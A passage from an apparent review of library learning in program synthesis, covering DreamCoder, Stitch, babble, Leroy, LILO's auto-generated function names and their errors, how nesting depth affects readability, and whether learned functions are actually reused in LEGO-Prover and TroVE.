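The primitive `side` draws one side of the shape, and `repRot` repeats it while rotating. The pattern is a function that draws a regular polygon with X sides and size Y, and a person might well have written it. In an example with three drawings, it reduces the code from 208 nodes to 72.

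Those drawings contained some code that had no effect, such as scaling a hexagon by a factor of 1. Cao and colleagues removed it, which brought the original programs down to 196 nodes. But a method that only compares text then finds a polygon function without a size, and ends up with 81 nodes instead of 72. Given the rule that scaling by 1 changes nothing, babble puts the missing `scale` back in and reaches 72 again. So the way people write their code can determine which functions a text-matching system invents, and cleaner code can lead to a larger result. The node count also doesn't measure whether a reader would prefer a polygon function with or without a size, which is a matter of taste.

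The preference for specific patterns also makes an invented function only as general as its examples. From 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, babble derives "add one" rather than "add two numbers". If a collection contained only hexagons, the invented function would draw hexagons, and a reader would see no hint of other polygons.

On DreamCoder's tasks, babble compressed programs better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster, but it is still slower than Stitch. In larger collections of drawings, it found functions for polygons, rings of shapes and the dials of gadgets. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that babble can learn functions that match human intuition. The evidence is fairly weak, because they named the functions and parameters themselves, chose which ones to show, and left the question of readability to future user studies. They also suspect that the people who made the drawings generated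 them from ready-made functions such as "scaled polygon", in which case babble partly recovered ideas that people had put there.

### Functions from ordinary Python code

The languages discussed so far suit library learning because almost any piece of a program is a meaningful expression. Most everyday code, however, is imperative, meaning it consists of statements that run in order and change the values of variables. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stitch to a subset of Python. It translates Python into a Lisp-like form, runs Stitch on it, and translates the resulting functions back into Python.

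Many of the functions Stitch proposes do not work when translated back into Python. Stitch may propose half an addition, such as `exp +`, or a function that takes the symbol `==` as an argument, and Python allows neither. It may also extract code that changes a variable without passing the new value back to the rest of the program. Leroy removes the functions Python does not allow and adds missing arguments and return values to the others.

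Bellur and colleagues tried the tool on 122 test programs from a university course on compilers, with an average length of seven lines. Leroy discarded 3,123 incomplete fragments, 32 functions with impossible arguments, and about 42,000 candidates with fewer than 20 nodes. Six functions remained. They made the programs about 4% smaller, but with the library included, the total grew by 1.2%. One of the six occurs in three places:

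```
def assign_print(_param0, _param1, _param2, _param3):
    _param1 = _param3
    _param0 = _param2
    return print(_param1 + _param0)
```

The function overwrites its first two arguments before using them, so their values make no difference. It only prints the sum of the third and fourth. In the original programs, the two assignments were probably ordinary steps with sensible variable names. The function is four lines of valid Python, but it is harder to read than `print(a + b)` because a reader has to trace four numbered parameters to discover that two of them are useless.

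As Bellur and colleagues acknowledge, short test programs with little repetition are difficult for any such tool. Real software might give better results. They also point out that people who extract functions from Python want readable code as well as short code, and that the measure Stitch maximises could include readability, but they had not tested this. Testing it would first require a numerical measure of readability that a computer can calculate for millions of candidates.

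### Functions chosen by the neural guide

DreamCoder, Stitch, babble and Leroy all judge a function by how well it compresses existing programs. People may judge differently. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 60 people built geometric patterns and could save parts for later. The parts they saved fitted the patterns still to come better than the patterns they had already finished.

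Compression also can't use unsolved tasks, since there are no programs to compress. DreamCoder's neural network can at least make predictions about them. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2024), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, use the network to decide which functions to add. They call their method dream decompiling because training stores knowledge about useful code in the network's weights, and the method tries to extract some of it.

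Their simpler variant adds the functions to which the network gives the highest average probability across all tasks. This favours small functions, since a large one always has a lower probability than any of its parts. The second variant also asks how much of the difficulty of writing a program a function would remove:

```
share = n × log q(f) / log q(ρ)
```

Here q(f) and q(ρ) are the probabilities that the network gives to the function and to the whole program, and n is the number of times the function occurs in the program. Suppose the network gives a program a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits, and a function that occurs once in it a probability of 1 in 64, which is 6 bits. The function then accounts for 60% of the difficulty. The method weights this share by how likely the network is to produce the function and the program for a given task, and averages over the tasks. If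 the network gives all functions the same probability, the result is close to the usual compression rule, which multiplies a function's size by its number of uses.

Palmarini and colleagues changed only this part of DreamCoder and compared the systems in six domains. Halfway through training, the second variant had a clear lead on new tasks in several domains. The lead peaked at about 13% in list processing and more than 17% in building towers, drawing and fitting mathematical formulas. There was little difference in text editing, and elsewhere the gap narrowed by the end of training. The network seems to help most when there are few solved tasks to learn from.

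DreamCoder still produces the candidate functions by rewriting its solutions, and the network only ranks them. The method doesn't translate the network's weights into a program, so it is not decompiling in the usual sense of reconstructing readable source code from machine code. The resulting functions are about as large as DreamCoder's, averaging roughly 4 to 8 components depending on the domain. Palmarini and colleagues did not examine whether people find them easier to read. The method makes a library harder to understand in one respect, because the reason for adding a function lies partly in the weights of a neural network, whereas anyone can check a compressing system's reason by counting nodes.

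## Deep nesting and the cost of reading it

DreamCoder writes each new solution using its current library, so the programs that reach the abstraction phase already contain calls to earlier inventions. The functions it creates from recurring pieces of those programs therefore often call older ones. An invented function's nesting depth is the length of the longest chain of invented functions, starting with itself, in which each calls the next. A function built only from primitives has a depth of 1, and a function that calls it has a depth of at least 2.

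The compression objective does not limit how deeply functions are nested, because Ellis and colleagues count each library function in a program as one node, no matter how many layers of code are beneath it.

More recent systems also build in layers. *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns finished layouts of analog circuits into Python programs and learns a library from them. It adds one function per round, rewrites all the programs with it, and starts the next round from the rewritten programs. A new function must save more code than it adds, and the system builds a value into it only if at least three programs have that value in the same place. Neither rule limits the number of layers.

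### Depth and performance

Systems with deeper libraries usually solve more tasks. Across DreamCoder's domains, Ellis and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.79 between the depth of a library and the share of tasks solved (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The number of functions in the library also correlated with the share solved, but less strongly.

The correlation does not prove that depth causes success. Each data point is one wake-sleep cycle of one run in one domain, and both depth and the number of solved tasks tend to rise during training. Depth is also not the only factor, since versions with a neural network solved more tasks than versions without one at every depth. Still, there is good reason to expect depth to help, because deep functions make solutions shorter and the search can only find short programs. Capping the depth to help readers would probably lose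 some solutions.

### Sorting a list in five calls

The clearest example is DreamCoder's program for sorting a list of numbers. DreamCoder trained on 109 list-processing tasks and built a library of about 20 functions. After six cycles, it found a sorting program with five function calls in less than ten minutes of search. The same program has 32 calls when written in primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years.

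DreamCoder got there in steps. It invented `filter`, used that to build a function for the maximum of a list, and used both to build a function that picks out a number by its rank, called `nth` here. With readable names, the three functions and the sorting program look like this:

```
filter(test, xs) =
  (fold (λ (x kept) (if (test x) (cons x kept) kept)) nil xs)

maximum(xs) =
  (car (filter (λ (a) (nil? (filter (λ (b) (> b a)) xs))) xs))

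nth(n, xs) =
  (maximum
    (filter (λ (a) (> n (length (filter (λ (b) (> a b)) xs)))) xs))

(λ (xs) (map (λ (i) (nth (+ i 1) xs)) (range (length xs))))
```

`filter` keeps the items that pass a test. `maximum` keeps the numbers that no other number in the list exceeds, and returns the first of them. `nth` keeps the numbers that have fewer than n smaller numbers in the list, and returns the largest of those. In the last line, `range` turns the length of the list into the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the program adds one to each to get n. For the list `[7 2 3]`, it runs like this:

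| n | Numbers that `nth` keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7, 2, 3 | 7 |

Ellis and colleagues describe `nth` as four layers deep, which is correct if the primitives count as the bottom layer. They also say the program reads naturally as "get the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3". But `nth` as defined here counts from the smallest number, so the program returns `[2 3 7]`, while their description, taken literally, would give `[7 3 2]`. A reader who relies on the description without reading the definition would get the order wrong.

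Expansion means replacing invented functions by their definitions. A reader can expand the whole program or stop partway:

| Functions expanded | Calls in the program | Definitions left to open |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3 |
| `nth` | 10 | 2 |
| `nth`, `maximum` | 20 | 1 |
| `nth`, `maximum`, `filter` | 32 | 0 |

Ellis and colleagues call the short form more interpretable and the full expansion "long and cryptic". For this program, they are probably right. Most programmers already know `filter` and `maximum`, so they only need to work out `nth`, and the version with ten calls may suit them best. Even someone who knows none of the three can read the program and all the definitions in 19 calls, excluding the call to `test`, because each function is defined only once in the library. That reader can then reuse those definitions to understand solutions to other tasks. The full expansion has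 nothing to look up, but the reader has to recognize that each of its six uses of `fold` does the job of `filter`.

Full expansion can also hide how parts of a program relate. ReLay first produces a flat program that draws every device and wire with its own call and coordinates. Chu and colleagues point out that such a program cannot express that two halves of a circuit mirror each other, or that a protective ring encloses both. Someone who wants wider transistors has to move every affected part by hand. ReLay then rewrites the flat program with loops and functions that express these relations, making it easier to understand and change.

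Layers help less when they don't match anything the reader knows. The function `fn0` from the earlier Stitch example, which multiplies two numbers and adds three, is easy to understand but hard to remember, so a reader may have to look it up again at the next call. If most layers are like this, the reader has to look up nearly every definition and keep track of how they fit together.

### How fast expansion grows

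The sorting program grows from 5 calls to 32 partly because `maximum` uses its list twice. That list comes from a filtering step that takes ten primitive calls, so the expansion contains those ten calls twice. Computing the list once and naming it would reduce the total to 22 calls.

With more layers, this kind of copying quickly gets out of hand. Suppose that each function calls the one below it twice, starting from a primitive `g`:

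```
f1(x)  = (g (g x))
f2(x)  = (f1 (f1 x))
f3(x)  = (f2 (f2 x))
...
f10(x) = (f9 (f9 x))
```

Suppose a library has ten short definitions, `f1` to `f10`, where `f1` calls `g` twice and each later function calls the previous one twice. The definitions contain only 20 calls in total, but fully expanding `f10` produces 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, calls of `g`. With three calls per definition instead of two, it would produce 59,049. A program of that size is too long to read in practice, so full expansion is not a practical alternative to reading a deep library layer by layer.

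However, the size of the expansion can exaggerate the difficulty. If `g` adds one to a number, then `f1` adds two, `f2` adds four, and a reader soon sees that `f10` adds 1,024. The reader can do this because every layer has a simple description. Without such descriptions, small misunderstandings accumulate. If a reader had a 95% chance of understanding each of ten layers correctly, and the mistakes were independent, they would have only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

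### A maze program in one line

Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, give an example of deep nesting with unfamiliar layers. They trained neural networks by trial and error to get through a maze and to play simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. They then recorded the networks' moves and used DreamCoder to find programs that make the same moves in the same situations. They hoped that reading these programs and the library DreamCoder built would show what the networks had learned.

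The tasks began with sequences of three moves and became longer as the system improved. For the maze, DreamCoder invented 17 functions, one of which uses seven earlier ones. One of its programs reproduces 24 consecutive decisions in a single line, laid out here over two and with readable names for the inputs:

```
(λ (view facing)
  (f5 view 0 (if (eq-direction? facing direction-3) goal-obj empty-obj) 3))
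```

The inputs are the visible part of the maze and the direction in which the agent is facing. The line shows that the direction matters, and that the program has something to do with goals and empty cells. But it doesn't show what the agent can do. The two possible actions, turning left and moving forward, appear only in `f0`, which the reader reaches by going from `f5` to `f4` and so on down. Eberhardinger and colleagues print the expanded program as 13 lines of nested lambdas. With three of the cells labelled A, B and C, the functions do the following:

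| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `f0` | turns left if two objects match, otherwise moves forward |
| `f1` | passes a given object and cell A to `f0` |
| `f2` | picks the object for `f1`: the content of cell C if a condition holds, otherwise a wall |
| `f3` | sets that condition: a given cell is empty and another test succeeds |
| `f4` | passes cell A to `f3` as the given cell |
| `f5` | supplies the other test, which checks what is in cell B |

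Together, this amounts to a fairly simple rule. The agent turns left if A is a wall. It also turns left if A and C are both empty and B contains the goal (when the agent faces direction 3) or is empty (when it faces any other direction). Otherwise, it moves forward.

The six layers of functions express a rule that fits into a few sentences. None of the functions corresponds to an idea such as "dead end" or "junction", and `f4` does little more than pass on a cell that `f1` later looks up again. The boundaries between the functions reflect which pieces of code recurred in other programs. The short form is harder to use than the 13 lines because a reader has to collect all six definitions from the library. The rule in plain words is easier to use than either, but someone has to work it out first.

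### Flatter libraries

A library with fewer layers isn't necessarily easier to read. Eberhardinger and colleagues built a second system, LibT5, in which a language model writes the programs and DreamCoder's method extracts functions from them. For the maze, LibT5 invented 27 functions. They lack the deep hierarchy of DreamCoder's library, but many of them do much the same thing. The researchers suspect that the language model writes the same program in many ways, and that the extraction method then takes a function from each variant. A reader has fewer layers to go through but must compare similar functions to see whether they differ.

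DreamCoder's 2018 predecessor built 14 functions on the basic programming tasks from which DreamCoder derived `map`, while DreamCoder built 11. Ellis and colleagues describe the older system's functions as less generic, and that system could not solve the harder tasks. General functions can therefore reduce the number of definitions a person has to learn, even if they add layers.

Space Invaders is an exception to the link between depth and performance. LibT5's library for that game was larger than DreamCoder's (23 functions to 15) and deeper, yet LibT5 reproduced the agent's moves less well than the other methods, including the same language model without a library. Its programs were also more complicated than necessary, because it used library functions even where the original primitives would have been simpler. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest making the more complex functions less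 probable, so that the system writes simpler programs. The system could still use deep functions where it needs them.

### Following one decision at a time

Eberhardinger and colleagues also offer a tool for following a program without reading its nested code. It goes through the program's call graph, which shows which functions call which, and logs each call with its inputs. It then draws the maze as the agent sees it and highlights the cells the program checked before choosing an action. For the one-line program, a reader sees a few yellow cells and the word "forward" or "left".

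The pictures make it easy to see which parts of the maze mattered to a decision. They don't show how the program combined what it found there, so the reader still needs the log or the code for that. Each picture also covers only one situation, so someone who has seen several may not know what the program would do in a new one.

Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that the explanations can be wrong about the original agent. Each program imitates only part of a run. The longest sequences that any method could imitate had about 50 moves, whereas a full run can have up to 1,000. A program may match the network for 24 moves using different logic and then differ on the 25th. The researchers consider programs for longer sequences more reliable because they account for more of the agent's behaviour. They did not test whether the code or the pictures helped people predict the agent's moves.

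### Evidence from human readers

No published study appears to have timed people reading a learned library with several layers. The closest evidence comes from Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, who tested programs with a single invented layer. They work on inductive logic programming, in which a system learns logical rules from examples. Such a system can invent a new relation, much as DreamCoder invents a function. One of their programs defines "great-grandparent":

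```
p(A,D)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between two relations means "and". The invented relation `p1` means "parent". Without `p1`, the definition needs eight rules, one for each combination of father and mother over three generations.

The researchers gave four such programs to 78 students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of these rules. Each student saw two programs with `p1` and two without. Some students saw `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. For each program, the students answered seven questions, such as whether the relation held between two given people. The test measured whether they could apply a program to particular cases and how long they took.

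The invented relation, `p1`, did not help in general. The only sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, the program it shortens most. There, students who saw no meaningful names and had not yet been asked what the program meant answered about 1.6 more questions correctly with `p1` than without it. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09), especially since it was one of several comparisons.

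This was also a favourable case for an invented layer, since everyone knows what a parent is. But the students correctly answered an average of about 6.2 of the seven questions on great-grandparent, which left little room for improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that layers are useless, and it provides little evidence about chains of six unfamiliar functions.

The hardest program was a short one. It defines "ancestor" recursively, so that the relation calls itself:

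```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,B).
p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p(B,C).
```

With the two rules for `p1`, the program has four rules, compared with eight for great-grandparent without `p1`. But students answered only about 4.2 of the seven questions correctly. A recursive definition is a kind of nesting without a fixed depth, in which the reader has to work out how many times the relation will call itself. All students saw this program last, so tiredness may have played a part, but the result is still a reason not to use length as a measure of difficulty.

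Students who recognised the concept gave much better answers. The 32 who correctly identified the ancestor relation scored 5.75 on average, while the 39 who misidentified it scored 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues note that cause and effect could run either way, because students who can work through a program may find it easier to say what it means. Still, the difference fits the idea that layers are easiest to read when they match concepts the reader already has.

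People also build abstractions in layers. In the pattern-building experiments by Hernandez Cano and colleagues, 30 participants worked through a series in which every new pattern could extend an earlier one, and they could reuse any part they had saved. They completed 92% of the patterns. But they had made the parts themselves and knew what each was for, while someone reading a learned library has to work that out from the code.

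## Names and documentation for nameless functions

Readers understand a piece of code better when they recognise the concept behind it, and a good name is the quickest way to help them do so. But a name does not change what the code computes. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used this fact to argue that symbolic models are no easier to interpret than neural networks.

### Wentworth's argument about labels

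In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that replacing every label in a causal diagram with a random string would leave the model's content unchanged. The example is a diagram of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Almost anyone can follow this, but the underlying mathematics doesn't use the words. The same nodes and arrows could stand for the season, the temperature of a room, exercise, sleep quality and the next day's productivity.

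Wentworth takes interpretability to mean matching the symbols inside a model to things in the world. People who study neural networks count finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees as a success. The equivalent for a symbolic model is to remove the labels and work out again what each node stands for. Wentworth sees no reason why this should be easier than interpreting neurons, so he denies that symbolic models are more interpretable. He even thinks labels can do harm, because someone who sees the word "sprinkler" on a node may believe they know what it represents, whereas with an unlabelled neuron they at least know that they don't.

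The premise about labels holds exactly for a finished program, because renaming `map` to `fn_3` throughout a library doesn't change the output of any program in it. The comparison with neurons is weaker. A node in a causal diagram has only a label and some arrows, but an invented function also has a definition. A reader who looks up `fn_42` finds the five vowels and can work out what it matches, so structure can be readable without names. This works because the definition is ultimately made of letters, as are the program's inputs. It would not work for a function called "tree" that takes the pixels of a photograph. A reader could know its whole definition and still not know whether it picks out trees in every photograph, which is the case Wentworth has in mind.

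Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, agreed with the main point in a comment but thought the title too strong. If a symbolic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parts and a neural network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, probably nobody can interpret either. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so the symbolic model's advantage depends on whether it has few enough parts for a person to understand. Byrnes expects that a model with human-level general intelligence would have too many. Today's learned libraries are closer to the first case, often with only ten or twenty invented functions.

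### Functions chosen to match words

People who set tasks for a synthesis system can usually describe them in words, and those words are a possible source of names. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, gave DreamCoder descriptions such as "large six gon" along with its tasks. Their system, LAPS, uses the descriptions to influence which functions DreamCoder invents, but it doesn't write names for them.

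The difficulty they wanted to solve shows up in drawing. From solutions for large polygons, compression may produce the first of these functions, although a programmer would probably prefer the second:

```
(λ (x)   (for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line 3) (/ 2π x))))
(λ (x y) (for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line y) (/ 2π x))))
```

Both draw a polygon with x sides. The first fixes the length of a side at 3, which saves an argument in every call as long as all the polygons are large. The second can also draw a small nonagon. LAPS estimates how strongly each function goes with each word, and scores a description by multiplying these probabilities:

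```
P(description | program) ∝ ∏ P(word | function)
```

LAPS multiplies probabilities for every pairing of a word in the description with a function in the program. It scores libraries higher when their functions correspond closely to single words. Since "gon" occurs in descriptions of polygons of every size, this should favour a function for polygons in general. LAPS also uses the probabilities to guide its search, and assumes that an unfamiliar word probably refers to a function it has seldom used so far.

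| Share of new tasks solved | String editing | Drawing | Scene questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder without descriptions | 33% | 43% | 74% |
| Descriptions guide the search | 57% | 80% | 82% |
| Descriptions also guide invention | 55% | 82% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from better search. Letting the words influence the choice of functions clearly helped only with the scene questions. There is also evidence that the libraries themselves were better. When Wong and colleagues ran a plain search without descriptions, it solved 62% of the drawing tasks with the best LAPS library and 41% with DreamCoder's best. The LAPS library may have done better partly because LAPS had solved more training tasks and so had more programs to learn from.

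The functions LAPS invents still have no names. A reader can look up the words LAPS associates with each function, which are useful hints but not documentation.

### How LILO writes names

Grand and colleagues, who found DreamCoder's libraries hard to decipher, designed LILO to document its functions as well as invent them. LILO repeats a cycle of searching, compressing and documenting. In the search step, a language model receives the library, some solved tasks with their descriptions, and the description of a new task. The model writes up to 16 candidate programs, and LILO keeps those that pass the task's examples. A slower search like DreamCoder's then looks for solutions the language model missed.

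Stitch compresses the solutions into at most ten new functions, each with up to three arguments. It is fast enough that LILO can discard the old library in every cycle and build a new one from the original primitives. DreamCoder instead keeps building on its early functions, including poor ones.

In the documentation step, called AutoDoc, a language model names the functions one at a time. It sees the function's code, up to ten solved tasks that use the function, and the rest of the library with the names assigned so far. It then writes a name and a short description. In string editing, the first function was the list of five vowels, and the model called it `vowel_regex` ("regex" is short for regular expression, a pattern for matching text). From then on, that name replaced `fn_42` wherever it occurred. Here is a later function, with letters for its variables, before and after the functions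 it calls received names:

```
(λ (x y z) (fn_46 z (fn_44 z y x) (not fn_42)))

(λ (x y z)
  (replace_if_match_substring z
    (replace_first_occurrence z y x)
    (not vowel_regex)))
```

The first version gives almost no clue to the function's purpose. In the second, "not a vowel" suggests consonants, and the model named the function `replace_consonant_with_substring`. Accurate early names therefore make later functions easier to name.

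### Whether the names helped

To measure the effect of names, Grand and colleagues switched off the slower search, so the language model had to solve every task by itself. They compared its results without a library, with nameless functions, and with AutoDoc's names and descriptions, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Share of new tasks solved | String editing | Scene questions | Drawing |
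|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Nameless functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Named functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Full LILO, with slower search | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

The language model did worse at all three kinds of task when the functions had no names. The average loss was 22.93 points for string editing, 2.91 for scene questions and 11.11 for drawing. The paper gives the string-editing loss as 30.60 points, but that figure compares the best runs instead of the averages.

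Adding names and descriptions recovered 9.73, 2.27 and 0.00 points. Only the first gain is convincing, because results for the scene questions varied by more than two points from run to run. Even with names, the language model did no better than without a library. The library helped only when combined with the slower search, and then mainly in drawing. The full system averaged 49% on drawing, compared with 38% for a version with both kinds of search but no library, although the runs varied widely.

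Grand and colleagues think nameless functions acted like deliberately obscured code. The language model was trained on code with meaningful names, and it had difficulty identifying where a function like `fn_43` would be appropriate. This also limits Wentworth's premise. Names don't change what a finished program does, but they influence which programs LILO writes next, because its language model reads the names. A false name can therefore lead to worse programs.

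These figures measure how Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, used a library in 2023. A current model might depend on names much less, and Grand and colleagues did not test whether the names helped people.

There is little evidence from human readers, and it is mixed. Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol public for a group of people if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. "Mother" is public for nearly everyone, but "anthracene" only for people who know some chemistry. They concluded from their experiments that anonymous symbols affect how well people understand a program. But *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, meaningful names did not consistently make people answer faster. Encouraging participants to name the intermediate concepts did not help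 either. The programs in that experiment defined simple family relations, and names might matter more in a library with dozens of definitions to remember.

### False names

AutoDoc's instructions allowed the language model to leave a function unnamed if it couldn't produce a good name, but it named every function, and some of the names are wrong. Grand and colleagues discuss several errors in the drawing library. They printed all three libraries in full, so anyone can compare the names with the code and find more.

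| Function | According to its name or description | According to its code |
|---|---|---|
| `double_length_loop_move_rotate` | doubles the length of each step | makes every step two units long |
| `replace_first_occurrence` | replaces the first occurrence of a given text | replaces the first letter, whatever it is |
| `append_reverse_cdr` | reverses the order of the letters | replaces the last letter |
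| `filter_objects_by_material` | keeps objects of a specified material | keeps metal objects |

The first function draws an ordinary triangle, but someone who believes its description will expect the sides to get longer and longer and never meet. "Medium polygon" would have been a better name. The solved tasks shown to the model had descriptions close to this, such as "a medium 5 gon", but the model named the function after its inner workings.

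Grand and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the order in which the functions are named, because the model repeats statements that were true of an earlier function. The description of one drawing function mentions "incrementing the angle of each side on each iteration", which is defensible, since the pen's direction does change by a fixed amount each time. In the descriptions of two later snowflake functions, the angle of rotation itself increases with every step, although the code makes equal turns. These two descriptions are identical, even though one function draws arms twice as large. In the next description, the step length increases instead.

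Another error appears in six of the string-editing library's ten descriptions, which mention pieces of text "separated by periods". The code does split words at `'.'`, but in this language a dot matches any letter, so the functions split a word into its letters.

The function `replace_first_occurrence`, for example, has a misleading name. If it is given the word "duck" and the letters "c" and "u", a reader would probably expect it to replace the first c with u and return "duuk". Instead, it replaces the d with u and c and returns "ucuck". This behavior is correct for the tasks that use the function, such as replacing an initial vowel with "uc".

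All of these errors come to light as soon as someone reads the definition. The scene library contains one that is harder to spot. Two of its functions share the description "Returns a list of objects in the input list that have the specified color". With readable variable names, they are:

```
filter_by_color(color, scene) =
  (fold (λ (item kept)
          (if (has-color? item color) (add item kept) kept))
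        empty scene)

filter_objects_by_color(color, scene) =
  (fold (λ (item kept)
          (map (λ (x) (if (has-color? x color) x item)) kept))
        scene scene)
```

The first function starts with an empty list and adds every object of the right colour. The second starts with the whole scene and keeps overwriting objects of the wrong colour with other objects. When asked for red in a scene that contains something red, both return only red objects, though the second may repeat some. In a scene with two blue objects and nothing red, the first returns an empty list, while the second returns one of the blue objects twice. A program that used the second function to count red objects would then count blue ones. Few readers would guess this from the name, and many would miss it in the code.

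These cases support Wentworth's warning about labels, but they count against his claim that symbolic models are as hard to check as neural ones. One run on "duck" shows that `replace_first_occurrence` has the wrong name. This check is possible because nothing in LILO's tasks needs to be matched to the outside world. Even its scenes are lists of objects that people have already labelled "metal" or "red". LILO therefore does not show how anyone would check a name like "tree".

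A familiar name may also discourage readers from consulting a function's documentation. *Renaissance of Literate Programming in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which language models wrote functions in Scheme with documentation at hand. When the functions had standard names like `map`, the models relied on the documentation about 70% of the time and otherwise on their training. They relied on the documentation more when the names were unusual. If people behave similarly, giving a familiar name to a function that differs slightly from the standard one could be worse than giving it a number.

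### Models and people as judges of names

One way to catch bad names is to collect several and vote. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tried this with logical rules like those for "great-grandparent". They hid the names of some relations and had seven language models each suggest three new names per relation and pick one as the best. Four of the models then scored the candidates, giving 1 point for a correct and precise name, half a point for one that was too general, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people scored most of the same names.

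The two strongest models, both from OpenAI, found correct names for all the hidden family relations and nearly all of the 16 mathematical ones. But most of the models confused "is a divisor of" with "is divisible by", which reverses the relation (3 is a divisor of 12, and 12 is divisible by 3). One model suggested the right name, but the model judges chose the wrong one. They also chose `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` for a relation that only multiplies two numbers. Like some of LILO's names, it describes where the relation occurs but not what it does.

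As a group, the people chose correctly in both cases, but individuals were less reliable. For one of the family relations, four of the fourteen gave the wrong answer "ancestor" full marks, and another four gave it half marks. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a name is accurate, even when the concept is familiar.

Gentili and colleagues also hid 24 names in a real set of rules about the structure of chemical compounds, and there the method failed. Some suggested names resembled the originals, but the researchers could not tell whether most of the suggestions were meaningful and thought a chemist would have to decide. They point out that hiding nearly all the names made the task unusually hard. Still, this test is probably closer to naming functions in an unfamiliar learned library than the family-relations test is, because language models' training data includes plenty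 of rules about parents and cousins.

A person had chosen each of these hidden names, so there was an original to compare with. Many invented functions have no original name. For a function like Stitch's `fn0`, which multiplies two numbers and adds three, the best available name just restates the code.

### Tying a description to behaviour

Testing a function's code doesn't necessarily test its name. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes new relations with names and definitions. A logic system tests whether the rules are consistent and explain the examples, and returns any failures to the language model for revision. This can improve the definitions, but the same rules would pass under any other name. The paper calls the invention of relations by language models a research programme, not a completed result.

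*ShapeLib* (2025), a system that learns functions for building three-dimensional shapes, reverses LILO's order. A language model first writes a function's description and list of inputs, then examples of its use, and finally several versions of the code. The system runs each version with many different inputs and compares the results with parts of example shapes. If the best version reproduces parts of several shapes, the system keeps the function. Otherwise, it deletes the function and its description. A description that is kept can still be inaccurate, because the system checks the code against the shapes but not against the description.

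Grand and colleagues suggest that future systems verify their documentation. One direct way would be for a person or a second language model to read only the name and description, write down the expected output for a few inputs, and then run the function to compare. Testing `replace_first_occurrence` on the word "duck" would reveal its error at once. The error in `filter_objects_by_color` would be harder to catch, because someone would have to think of trying a scene with no object of the given colour.

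## Whether learned functions are reused and resemble those people invent

Once readers have worked out what a function does, they can use that knowledge each time it appears. If it appears only once, they have to look up a definition to understand a single call, and the code would have been shorter without the function. Programmers do sometimes split a long program into well-named single-use parts, but those parts serve as an outline of that program. DreamCoder and Stitch rarely produce single-use functions, because they only extract code that already recurs. In many newer systems, by contrast, a language model writes a helper function while solving one task and stores it in case later tasks need it.

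### Counting reuse in mathematics

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often two systems for mathematics reused lemmas or functions from their libraries in later tasks. LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can verify. Its prover writes the proofs, while its evolver works on lemmas (small theorems for use in larger proofs) and adds them to a library. The second system, TroVE, answers mathematical word problems by writing Python programs and collects helper functions as it does so. The developers of both systems had reported higher accuracy with a library than without one.

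The researchers searched for reused lemmas in LEGO-Prover's published logs for miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions, twice if it appeared in three, and so on. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the prover in its successful attempts. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Because the prover might have altered a lemma slightly, the researchers also searched for the names alone. Six names occurred in two solutions, and none occurred in three.

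TroVE's developers had not released logs, so the researchers reran the system on 3,201 competition-style questions from the MATH dataset, using CodeLlama, a small open model. The final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once.

To find out what else could explain the reported gains, the researchers prevented reuse. They gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library, so no lemma could pass between problems. On 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, this version solved one fewer than the original. They also stopped TroVE from importing library functions but kept its 15 attempts per question. Its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They suggested that LEGO-Prover benefits from self-correction, since the evolver returns to lemmas that failed, and that TroVE benefits from self-consistency, generating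 many answers and picking the most common one.

The LEGO-Prover test was very small. The researchers also suspected that the questions in MATH are too varied for a learned library to help much, because Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the questions have in common.

### Lemmas as examples to adapt

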